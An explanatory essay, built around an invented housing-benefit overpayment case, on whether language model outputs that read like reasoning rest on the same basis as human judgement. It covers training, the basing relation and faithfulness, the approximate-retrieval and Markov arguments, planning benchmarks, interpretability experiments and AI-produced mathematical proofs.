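# Do AI outputs that resemble reasoning rest on the same basis as human judgement?

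## What predictions, judgements and reasons are

Councils, courts, banks and employers use two kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) when making decisions about people. Predictive systems use patterns in past cases to turn recorded facts about a new case into a score or category. Generative systems, chiefly language models, produce text, which can include a verdict and reasons for it. Those reasons often read like a careful official's. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether anything like an official's judgement produces them, and the answer matters to anyone who has to check such decisions.

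An invented case illustrates the dispute. Mrs Lowe is 76 and gets housing benefit, a British payment towards rent. Citizens Advice's *How to claim Housing Benefit* explains that this benefit has ended for most people under State Pension age. Her husband died in January and she did not tell the council. It kept paying her at the couple's rate, £60 a week too much, for 30 weeks until a data check revealed the death. She owes £1,800, has £2,000 in savings, and has asked the council to waive the debt.

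The law lets the council choose whether to recover the overpayment. The Department for Work and Pensions classes a failure to report a change as "claimant error", which makes the money recoverable. But *Part 2* of its guide to overpayments (2024) separates whether a council can recover a debt from whether it should, and rules out a blanket policy of always recovering. A person or a machine therefore has to decide whether to recover the money from Mrs Lowe.

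### A score

Suppose the council owns a program that estimates the chance that a debtor will repay in full within four years. It multiplies each recorded fact by a weight and adds up the results. All the numbers here are invented.

| Fact on record | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting constant | | | −0.50 |
| Housing benefit still in payment (1 = yes) | 1 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
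| Debt, in thousands of pounds | 1.8 | −0.50 | −0.90 |
| Savings, in thousands of pounds | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| No partner in the household (1 = yes) | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Total | | | 0.80 |

A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the total z into a probability between 0 and 1. For Mrs Lowe, z is 0.80 and the probability is 0.69. The council pursues every debt that scores above 0.60, so the program marks hers for recovery.

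A fitting procedure, rather than a person, set those weights. It adjusted them until the probabilities for old debts matched what had happened to those debts as closely as possible. Her husband's death enters the sum only as a household size of one, so the sum would be the same if he had left her instead.

The Department for Work and Pensions uses a real model of this kind for a different purpose. Its *Appendix A* (2021), a set of answers to councils' questions, describes logistic equations (the kind just shown) and linear ones that use eleven facts, including age, gender, capital and whether the claimant has a partner. The equations estimate how far a claim is likely to fall, which helps councils choose claims to review. The model is still in use. According to the Department's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy initiative for the financial year ending March 2027* (2026), every live claim gets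 a risk score, but councils need not review claims in order of score and should apply local knowledge. How a program computes a score is a separate question from how accurate that score can be about one person.

### A letter

Suppose an official gives the file to a language model and asks for a decision letter. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. After "Having considered your circumstances, the council has decided", a hypothetical model might give "not" a probability of 0.58, "to" 0.27, "that" 0.12, and all other tokens a combined 0.03. The program picks one token, often at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the next one.

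If it picks "not", the likely continuation is "to waive repayment", followed by reasons: Mrs Lowe had a duty to report the change, she has savings, and the council must protect public funds. If it picks "to", the letter may grant a waiver and give reasons for that instead. The reasons may still be connected to the choice of word, since the 0.58 was computed from the whole file, including the bereavement. But the procedure alone does not show which parts of the file made the figure 0.58 rather than 0.20.

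The probabilities come from training, which usually happens in stages. In pretraining, developers run the model on an enormous body of text and adjust its weights so that it predicts that text better. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective as maximising the sum, over every position t, of log P(x_t | x_<t), where x_t is the token at that position and x_<t is everything before it. If the next word in a real letter is "not" and the model gives it a probability of 0.58, that position contributes log 0.58, or about −0.54. With a probability of 0.03, it would contribute about −3.5. Training therefore raises the probability of the words people actually wrote. A model trained on thousands of official letters can produce the standard phrases of a refusal, and it also acquires much information about pensions, funerals and debt, because that information improves its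 predictions.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers fine-tune it on example answers and then on human feedback. In the usual sequence, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model writes several responses, people rank them, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ranking. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. The reward model, itself a predictive system, usually gives each response a number. The same curve used for Mrs Lowe's debt converts the gap between two responses' numbers into a probability, so a lead of 0.80 means a predicted 69% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response.

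Current models still go through something like this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in its July 2026 system card (a technical account published with a model) for Claude Opus 5 that it pays crowd workers to choose between responses. A rater comparing two refusal letters sees only the letters, not what produced them, so the rater can at most reward a letter that reads as fair and well reasoned.

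The remaining stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as sums, proofs and computer code. The model makes many attempts, a program checks each result, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage, training reshapes attempts the model already makes and cannot reinforce one it never makes. This stage contributes much to reasoning models, which write out intermediate text called a chain of thought before they answer. The guide adds that developers often skip preference training for that kind of work.

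The same guide sums up this stage as "RL gives it judgment", but a checker can reward a right answer only where one exists. It can confirm that 30 weeks at £60 comes to £1,800, but it has no right answer to compare with a decision about a waiver. Whatever a model gains from checkable tasks would have to carry over to Mrs Lowe's case, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### An officer

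An officer with the same file works from *Part 4* of the Department for Work and Pensions' guide, the chapter on recovery and write-offs. Some of the officer's work is arithmetic. The Department counts hardship as proven when a claimant's income, less priority debts such as rent and fuel, is more than £11.25 a week below what the benefit rules allow for living costs, called the "applicable amount". If Mrs Lowe's is £25 a week below, she meets the test.

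Proven hardship means only that the council may consider a write-off, and no further arithmetic decides whether it should. Officials write that "discretion cannot be prescriptive" and describe not recovering the debt as an exceptional step. They list factors that may be relevant, including illness, savings and the possibility of postponing the debt or writing off part of it, but say the list is not exhaustive. Orkney Islands Council's *Housing Benefit Overpayments Policy* (2015) has its own list, which includes the cause of the overpayment, any advice the claimant received and any mistake by an official agency, but neither document assigns weights to the factors.

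So the officer has to weigh hardship against fault, and both against fairness. The officer must judge whether Mrs Lowe kept quiet to keep the money or because a registrar told her the council would be informed, and whether the £2,000 is there to fall back on or is meant for the headstone. Other widows in the borough reported the death and immediately lost the £60 a week. The Department also warns that repeated write-offs remove the incentive to report changes. Mrs Lowe is 76, and at the standard maximum deduction of £11.25 a week, the rate from April 2021, the debt would take 160 weeks to clear.

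Judgement here means deciding what to believe or do in a particular case by weighing considerations that no rule settles in advance. It is moral when the considerations concern what people owe one another, as fault, hardship and fairness do, and contextual when the importance of a fact depends on the other facts. The invented score cannot reflect such context, because each thousand pounds of savings adds 0.25 whatever the money is for. This is a limit of simple sums, not of prediction in general. The Department's own model uses different equations for claims above and below £120, and larger predictive systems can fit far more complex dependencies. But they can do so only if somebody has recorded the facts, and the file has no field for the headstone.

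### What produced an answer and what supports it

The causal basis of an answer is what produced it, and its justification is the set of considerations that support it, whether or not they helped produce it. A letter of reasons gives a justification, good or bad, but readers tend to take it as an account of the causal basis as well.

Even in ordinary office work, the justification for a decision can differ from its causal basis. When a claimant's error leads to an overpayment, central government pays the council a subsidy of 40% of the amount, and the council also keeps whatever it recovers. If Mrs Lowe repays, the council ends up with £720 plus £1,800. If the council waives the debt, it is £1,080 out of pocket. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Pursuing Housing Benefit overpayment recovery effectively* (2025) advises councils to set recovery targets and also to treat each case individually.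 An officer who is short of the month's target might refuse Mrs Lowe for that reason alone, then write a sound letter about her savings and her duty to report. The justification may be good, but the causal basis is bad, because the target would have led the officer to refuse any claimant.

The score can produce the same mismatch in Mrs Lowe's favour. If she had no savings, z would fall to 0.30 and the probability to 0.57, and the program would drop the debt. Her hardship would support that result, but the program would drop the debt because she was a poor prospect for collection. An equally poor claimant from whom the council could collect more easily would still have to pay.

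In the reverse case, an officer reads the whole file and waives the debt because of the hardship and the bereavement but, pressed for time, writes that the debt is too small to be worth collecting. The officer based the decision on the right considerations, but the written justification is poor because the Department's example of an uneconomic debt is £5 that costs £10 to recover.

Philosophers call this the basing relation. *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines it as the relation between a belief and a reason for which someone holds it. Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, uses it to distinguish a justified belief from a merely justifiable one, where the person has good reasons for the belief but does not hold it because of them. Bondy and Carter, in *Well-Founded Belief*, draw a parallel with doing the right thing for the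 wrong reasons. Turri, in *Believing For a Reason*, argues for a presumption that belief and action should be treated alike here, which would bring decisions such as the council's under the same account.

Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, notes that a reason can cause a belief without being its basis. Suppose the thought of Mrs Lowe's poverty so upset an officer that the officer ticked "waive" by mistake. Her hardship would have caused the waiver, but it would not have been the officer's reason for granting it. Bondy lists rival accounts of what makes a reason the basis of a belief, and they have very different implications for machines. On one account, a belief rests on a reason if the reason seems good to the believer, which requires that things seem some way to the believer. On another, it rests on a reason if the believer would tend to give up the belief on losing the reason.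 A researcher can look for a comparable pattern in a program by changing one fact in the file and running it again (a counterfactual test). A third account appeals to what the believer would say in defence of the belief. A language model can supply such a defence on request, so it would easily meet this condition.

Reading the letter closely is therefore a way to assess the justification. Identifying the causal basis requires other evidence, and researchers use the term "faithfulness" for how far a model's written reasoning can provide it.

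### Three questions and four positions

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that we should separate what a system observably does from claims about its underlying capacities, and settle those claims one capacity at a time. The same approach helps here because "the same basis as human judgement" can mean at least three things.

Is the mechanism alike? This asks whether what happens inside the program as it produces the refusal resembles what happens in the officer's head.

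One question is whether the same considerations affect the answer. A program quite unlike a brain might grant a waiver when there is hardship and real confusion after a death, and ignore the claimant's surname, while a human officer might disregard the hardship and confusion and be influenced by the surname.

Mrs Lowe has no right of appeal against a refusal to write off the debt, though a court can review a council that acts irrationally. It matters to her whether a person made the decision, takes responsibility for it, and can explain and change it. Knowing how an AI system works, or that its past answers were good, does not establish that there is such a person.

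Four positions differ on which of these questions matter most. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) presents two of them in direct disagreement, mostly about mathematics.

- AI output imitates judgement without exercising it: the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati suspects that reasoning models work mainly by "approximate retrieval" of reasoning-shaped text from their training data.
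- A predictive model can reason, since predicting what comes next may take real inference, and OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck holds of the company's mathematical work that "the model is reasoning like a human would".
- Human judgement is also less reasoned than it sounds, because people too reach verdicts by routes they cannot see and supply the reasons afterwards.
- A judgement needs someone who can answer for it, so that a refusal no one owns is not a judgement at all, however good its reasons.

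## The view that AI output only imitates judgement

The case for this view starts from the fact that a right answer, even a person's, does not show how it was reached. In *Epistemia in the classroom*, Bini and Quattrociocchi (2026) recall a sixth-grade pupil named Benny, whose teacher in 1973 thought him one of the best in the class at mathematics. Interviews revealed that he was following his own rules, which kept producing correct answers but had no mathematical meaning. On the imitation view, a language model is in Benny's position. Its letter to Mrs Lowe sounds like an officer's because it learned from letters officers wrote, and nothing weighed her hardship against her fault.

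### Text as a random walk

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) give the fullest statement of the view in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They describe text generation as a random walk. In this description, each token in a model's vocabulary is like a point on a map, with arrows to the tokens that might follow and a probability on each arrow. The model writes a letter by moving from token to token along these arrows. The probabilities depend on the whole text so far, so those on the arrows leading out of "decided" are different in Mrs Lowe's letter than in somebody else's.

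Proponents of this view argue that a language model chooses each next word by probability, and that nothing in this procedure tests whether a sentence is true. Developers can make the choice more or less random, but that changes only which continuations the program is likely to produce. True and false continuations come from the same distribution, so an invented fact is normal output rather than a malfunction. The program often returns to stock phrases, which a reader may mistake for a settled opinion, and its "conclusion" is only the point where it stopped generating text. More data and larger models improve the probabilities but, they hold, don't change the kind of process it is.

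### The seven differences

Quattrociocchi and colleagues break human judgement into seven stages and argue that people and language models differ at every one. They call these differences "fault lines".

The grounding fault is that people start from sight, sound and a shared situation, while models start from text. Anyone in the room can hear that "say that again and see what happens" is a threat, but a model with only the transcript may treat it as neutral. The parsing fault is that people see a scene with agents and intentions in it, while a model's software splits a string into tokens, and may split "therapist" into "the" and "rapist". The experience fault is that people remember events and have had an intuitive sense since early childhood of how objects behave and what others believe, while a model has statistics about which words occur together. A model may therefore accept a physical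 impossibility if such stories are common in its training text.

Some test results count against these examples. *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* summarises a comparison of three models with 1,907 people. GPT-4, a model from 2023, did at least as well as people on irony and hints, matched them at tracking false beliefs, and did worse only at spotting social blunders. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept that models have improved at sarcasm, but they cite a review that found performance drops sharply with indirect speech, cultural subtleties and messy real-world language. Either way, two systems that start from different things may still reach the same conclusion.

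The motivation fault is the claim that people care how things turn out and models do not. On this argument, training on human feedback makes a model behave as if it had preferences without giving it any. The example is a study in which models consistently answered that nobody should harass a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, but accepted torturing a woman for the same purpose. A person with a settled concern about harm to women would be unlikely to judge harassment less acceptable than torture.

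Proponents of this view hold that people reason about causes by asking what would have happened otherwise, while models follow correlations. They cite research in which models performed much worse when asked about unseen or hypothetical causal relations. This is good evidence of a weakness in the models tested, but weaker evidence about a model that passes the same test.

The metacognitive fault is the inability to notice that one does not know. A model has to produce a next token, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard "I'm not sure" as one more likely phrase rather than a signal of low confidence. But a model can produce tokens without giving a verdict, for example by writing "the file does not say enough". Experiments can test whether it does this at the right times. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning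 model, 100 planning problems that had no solution. It identified 27 of them as unsolvable and wrote out an impossible plan for 54. That is a poor result, though earlier models had identified almost none.

The last fault is the value fault. A human judgement expresses what the person cares about, and the person may have to live with its consequences. A model that contradicts itself loses nothing, and it can defend the refusal to Mrs Lowe only by generating more text. Better test scores would not close this gap or the motivation gap, since neither concerns performance.

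Quattrociocchi and colleagues call the result "epistemia": the plausibility of a text takes the place of any evaluation of it, and the reader feels they know something without having done the work of judging it. They distinguish it from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, because that term allows that the machine may deserve some trust as a judge, and they think a language model never does. Epistemia can therefore exist even when every answer is correct, as it would if a council sent out accurate letters all year without anyone having weighed a single case. This makes the charge hard to refute with test scores, but they cannot establish it either, so its supporters need evidence about what happens inside the model.

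### What the Markov argument leaves open

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, makes a more exact argument about the process by treating language models as Markov kernels. A Markov kernel is a rule that assigns to each possible input a probability distribution over outputs. A language model is one because, for any text x up to its maximum length, it gives a distribution κ(· | x) over the next token. Højer takes reasoning to mean thinking logically and systematically, and asks what that would look like in a kernel.

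One requirement is that rewording a text without changing its logic should barely change the output. For every such rewording t, the distance between κ(· | x) and κ(· | t(x)) should be at most some small ε. Højer uses total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Suppose an official rewords Mrs Lowe's file without changing the facts, and the probability of "not" falls from 0.58 to 0.48 while "to" rises from 0.27 to 0.37. The distance is (0.10 + 0.10)/2, or 0.10, so the rewording alone moved a tenth of the probability. The other requirement is that where y follows from x by a rule of logic, the model gives y a probability of at least 1 − δ, for some small δ.

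Training pushes a model to match the text in its data, but that objective does not force ε or δ to be small. Højer therefore concludes that when a model behaves consistently, it is reproducing regularities in the data. Højer would call this "inference", in the statistician's sense, rather than "reasoning".

The description is accurate, but it also fits systems that work in very different ways. A pocket calculator is a Markov kernel that gives "1,800" a probability of 1 after "30 × 60 =". A program that finds the most similar old letter and copies its next word is also a Markov kernel, and so is one that works out whether Mrs Lowe is more than £11.25 a week short and chooses its words accordingly. The dispute is about how these systems differ in arriving at their probabilities, and the kernel specifies only the probabilities. In principle, one could draw up a kernel for the officer too, listing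 the chance of each next word given the file and the letter so far.

The map of words can also mislead, because it suggests that the model stores the arrows. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 possible texts of just 100 tokens, and no training set covers more than a tiny fraction of them. Mrs Lowe's file is new, so the model has to compute its probabilities by a procedure that extends to texts nobody has written before. That procedure may be shallow or elaborate. Højer concedes that the kernel is only implicit in a real model and that this obscures its structure. The two measures are still useful, since researchers can estimate ε and δ for a particular model instead of arguing about all Markov processes at once.

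### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, proposes that a language model rebuilds an answer word by word from patterns in similar text. Kambhampati calls this approximate retrieval, in contrast to a database, which returns a stored record exactly. The result can pass for reasoning, just as a job candidate who has studied the question bank can seem to have worked out the answer in the interview.

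Unlike the Markov argument, this hypothesis makes a testable prediction. Kambhampati's group tested it on planning problems such as restacking blocks in a given order. They renamed the actions and objects, which keeps the logic the same but removes the resemblance to familiar text. For example, instead of unstacking one block from another, the program has to "feast" one object from another. Renaming makes no difference to ordinary planning software, but GPT-4, which had solved about 30% of the original block problems, did far worse on the renamed ones.

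Valmeekam and colleagues found the same with the standard models of September 2024. The best of them, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, and none reached 5% on the renamed ones. But o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones, and 37.3% when the new names were random strings. The researchers, who had long argued that language models do approximate retrieval, wrote that o1 seemed to have been trained as "an approximate reasoner".

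Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, ran the renaming test on newer models, using much harder problems, some with hundreds of blocks. They generated 360 new tasks, gave the models no tools, and had a separate program check every plan. The last row of the table gives the results for the strongest conventional planning program they used.

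| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's intermediate text shows that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem despite the disguise, so memory may have helped it there. On the four kinds it never identified, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total after the renaming. If it had been relying on familiar wording, the drop should have been far larger. The table is also a problem for the Markov argument, since the same description applies to both the model that solved nothing and the one that beat the planning software.

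Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, attribute the progress of reasoning models to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which compiles the checkers' verdicts into the model's weights. They also deny that the intermediate text is a record of thinking, partly because models can learn to solve problems even when the working they train on belongs to different problems. This training explains where the ability came from but does not show that the ability is illusory. But the reliance on checkable tasks limits how far the planning results apply elsewhere, because a program can check a plan or a mathematical proof but not a decision to waive Mrs Lowe's debt. The approximate retrieval account could therefore be wrong about planning in the newest models and still be roughly right about official letters.

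### An experiment on judging news outlets

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, studied a task closer to the officer's, which was deciding whether a news outlet is reliable. They gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language outlets and asked each model for a verdict, a political leaning and keywords to explain the verdict. They did not define "reliable". The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3. They compared the models' answers with ratings from NewsGuard, which assesses news sites against published standards.

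The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97% of the outlets it rates unreliable, but GPT-4o mini rejected 32% of the outlets it rates reliable and Llama 4 Maverick rejected 35%. Right-leaning outlets were affected most. Loru and colleagues attribute this to the training data rather than to partisanship. They think extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in the data, so a model marks down legitimate right-leaning journalism that shares some of the vocabulary. The keywords "trump", "biden" and "deep state" recurred for unreliable outlets, which fits that explanation.

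Then they removed the homepages and supplied only the web addresses. They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. GPT-4o mini's score fell slightly, from 0.79 to 0.77, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's fell from 0.86 to 0.78. This is the study's best evidence for the imitation view, because it means the models could reach most of their verdicts without reading anything the outlet had published. Still, a newspaper editor could do the same with a list of well-known titles, and we would call that knowledge of their reputations. A good score without the homepage also doesn't show what a model does when it has the homepage. Putting one outlet's homepage under another's address would help to show which of the two a model relies on, but the article reports no such test.

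To compare the model with people, Loru and colleagues recruited 50 Italian speakers with no training in assessing sources. Each participant chose and ranked five of six criteria, then browsed six Italian outlets. They read up to two articles on each outlet and said whether it was reliable. A chain of programs running on a single model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, followed the same steps. The researchers could compare the participants' results with the model's on 27 outlets.

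Both the participants and the model put factual accuracy first. After that, the participants gave more weight to style, such as manipulative language and professional writing. The model consistently ranked ownership transparency (whether a site declares who owns and funds it) in its top three, while the participants rarely chose it and often ranked it last. Loru and colleagues interpret the difference as a shift from reasoning about context and standards to approximating from patterns.

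The results don't fit that interpretation well. The participants' verdicts were not meaningfully related to NewsGuard's. The model identified every unreliable outlet. It was too severe, rejecting 77% of the outlets that participants trusted, but its verdicts were still closer to the experts' than the participants' were. Its criteria were closer too. Professional fact-checkers look into who is behind a site, as Loru and colleagues acknowledge, and most other people don't. So if the participants were exercising judgement and the model was not, judgement was less useful on this task than what the model did. A fairer comparison would have put professional fact-checkers through the same steps.

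The claim about mechanism is also an inference from keywords and rankings that the models produced on request. These are justifications, and something else could have caused the verdicts. Loru and colleagues often hedge accordingly, but they write that participants' ranking of accuracy first "likely reflects deliberative reasoning" and attribute the same choice by the model to word associations, although the ranking itself cannot support both conclusions.

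Later accounts of the study go further than the original article. Quattrociocchi's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, in Scientific American, describes 50 people and six models justifying their ratings, with the people drawing on outside facts and experience. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, cites the study as finding that people often withheld firm judgement where models were confident. In the published method, participants gave ratings on a five-point scale and a yes or no, and their results are presented alongside those of one model.

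The results may also not hold for the leading models of late 2026. GPT-4o mini and the two Gemini Flash models were small, cheap versions even when they were new, and none of the seven models tested was a reasoning model.

### Contact with the world

The main argument for the imitation view does not depend on that experiment. In the Scientific American article, Quattrociocchi imagines a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but has never encountered a body. The doctor's explanations might be fluent and even comforting, but patients who found out would feel that something essential was missing. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe human judgement as part of a loop in which mistakes meet resistance from the world, other people and institutions. They would probably say that a model trained on text can be outside that loop however well it scores.

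How far outside depends on what developers connect it to. Many models now accept images and sound. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that these models receive a ready-made numerical encoding and do not explore anything with a body. This seems a serious objection in the doctor's case, but it is less serious in the case of the officer, who never met Mr Lowe either and knows the household mostly from forms.

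Tools do more to weaken the argument. Suppose a model drafts the sentence "the registrar informed the council of the death", searches the council's records, and finds no such notice. The search result becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next probabilities, and the model may delete the claim. Kambhampati and colleagues have doubts about intermediate text but treat tool calls separately, because a call has to mean something outside the model. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that retrieval and tools make a system "more convincing rather than more knowing". This is plausible when a model cites documents it would have ignored if they had contradicted its answer. But when a search result changes the answer, the model has revised a claim in response to evidence, which is a large part of what Quattrociocchi and colleagues say it lacks. Researchers can test how reliably a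 particular model does this by giving it search results that contradict its draft.

An officer can also learn from the outcome of a decision. One who refuses a widow's claim and later learns that she fell behind with her rent may treat the next widow differently. A model's weights usually stay fixed while it is in use, so the outcome affects later cases only if someone adds it to the records the model reads or includes it in further training. A council could arrange either. But on Quattrociocchi and colleagues' account, a model with perfect records of what happened to every claimant would still have nothing at stake in the next refusal, and adding a camera, search tool or database would not change that.

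## The view that a predictive model can reason

People who think language models can reason start by pointing out that "it predicts the next word" describes what developers trained a model to do, but not how the model does it. For example, a training text might contain the words "The council overpaid her £60 a week for 30 weeks, a total of £". A model that gives "1,800" a high probability might have stored the sentence, or it might be able to multiply. The training objective measures only the prediction, so the model does equally well either way.

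### From prediction to procedure

Stored answers are of limited use to a model, because most of the text it has to continue is new. A model that had developed a way to multiply could complete the sentence for any amount and any number of weeks. Similarly, a sentence near the end of Mrs Lowe's letter may depend on who died, when, and who knew about it, so a model that keeps track of those facts will predict the sentence better than one that has only learned stock phrases.

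*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) compares training a language model to evolution, a simple process that produced very intricate organisms. The training algorithms are also simple, but "the mechanisms born of these algorithms appear to be quite complex". Training does not guarantee that a particular mechanism will develop, though. It changes the weights in whatever direction reduces the error, and a rough approximation of the mechanism may reduce it enough.

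Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also favours reliable methods, because a method that works on new problems earns more reward than a remembered answer. But lucky guesses and faulty methods earn reward too when they produce the right answer, so this training does not ensure that a model's methods are sound.

This argument is functional. It holds that whether a system reasons depends on what its internal steps do, not on what it is made of or how it acquired them. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in the essay *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, adds that reasoning is usually thought to require abstraction. Someone who can reason about addition can do any sum, not just 23 + 37. Mitchell describes a test of this on GPT-4, which was very good at working out what Python code would print. Python numbers the items in a list from 0. When researchers told GPT-4 to assume a version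 that numbers them from 1, its accuracy fell sharply, although a human programmer would presumably adapt easily. GPT-4 still often did better than chance on such altered tasks, and the researchers concluded that memorisation and reasoning can coexist on a continuum. A model may therefore do some of each, even within one answer.

### Tracing an inference inside a model

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the intermediate steps directly. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model the company released in October 2024. The units inside a model are hard to interpret because each one typically responds to many unrelated things. So the researchers trained a substitute model with 30 million "features", each active on few inputs and often matching a recognisable idea, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how the features influenced one another and the next word.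 Because the graph describes the substitute, they also suppressed or boosted the same features in the original model and checked whether its output changed as they had predicted from the graph.

The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to make "Austin" more likely. The model also used a shortcut alongside this two-step route. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This counterfactual test changed an intermediate step instead of the input. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain the result, because the prompt still contained "Dallas".

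Another experiment bears on whether such steps depend on familiar wording. The researchers asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and many of the same internal features were active in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. The result calls for some caution because they had to apply the new features at six times their normal strength. Still, retrieval of similar-looking text seems unlikely to explain it, since the French and Chinese prompts have almost no words in common.

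The best-known example is a model completing a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, which suggests that it didn't wait until the last word to look for a rhyme. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the new line ended in "a powerful habit", so the words leading up to the rhyme also changed. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

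These are good demonstrations that a next-word predictor can sometimes infer and plan, but how often it does so is much less clear. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose the published examples from those successes. They found planned rhymes in about half the poems. The substitute model is also incomplete, and the method takes as given how the original model moves information between words.

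Work on openly available models has produced mixed results. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a strict standard, under which a model plans only if it represents a future word early and that representation influences every word leading up to it. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that researchers could change the rhyme by intervening at the line break in Google's Gemma2 9B but not in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), the same kind of intervention worked on the larger Qwen-3 models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The words before the new rhyme changed too, but did not necessarily lead up to it any better. These models could aim for a rhyme without properly preparing for it, which falls short of what Haiku did in the rabbit example.

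Two-step inference also seems harder for models to learn than the Dallas example suggests. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test that gives a model three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asks about a year. The model has to answer at once, without writing down the person in between. Random guessing is right 33.3% of the time, and even models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat that. The best reached about 50%, but lost most of their advantage when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. The facts in this test were new to the models, whereas Dallas, Texas and Austin had probably appeared together many times in Haiku's training data. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on such mechanisms, concludes that models frequently bypass the intermediate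 step. Some, for instance, treat subtraction as if the order of the numbers made no difference.

A model that writes out its intermediate results has less to work out internally, because each written step becomes part of the input for the next. Small models' failures at inference without written steps are therefore weak evidence of what a large reasoning model can do with thousands of words of working.

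### Proofs nobody had written

New theorems provide a different kind of evidence because they cannot be in the training data. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had settled a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946: if you place n points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? In a square grid with unit spacing, each point has a neighbour to its right and another above it, except at the edges, so there are about 2n such pairs. Erdős found a better arrangement, with n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that this would be true of every arrangement.

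The model disproved this by showing that, for infinitely many values of n, there are arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Because δ doesn't shrink as n grows, the new arrangements beat Erdős's by any chosen factor for large enough n. According to OpenAI, the model was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one built for mathematics, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. One number theorist, Arul Shankar, took it to show that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* quotes another mathematician, Daniel Litt, who called it "the unique, interesting result produced autonomously by A.I. so far".

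In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem that asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The manuscript, *Finite time blowup for Navier-Stokes*, concludes that they can. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) take such results as a sign that reasoning models have some ability to solve problems unlike those in their training data.

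The model can't have recalled a stored solution to the geometry problem, because nobody had written one, and most specialists expected the opposite answer. It could still have recombined known ideas. The proof depends on infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory, which OpenAI says algebraic number theorists already knew well. Their connection to distances between points was unexpected. Kambhampati, who proposed the approximate retrieval account, told Quanta Magazine that a model need only absorb enough examples of what steps look like to end up "stitching together" a plausible result, which somebody can then verify.

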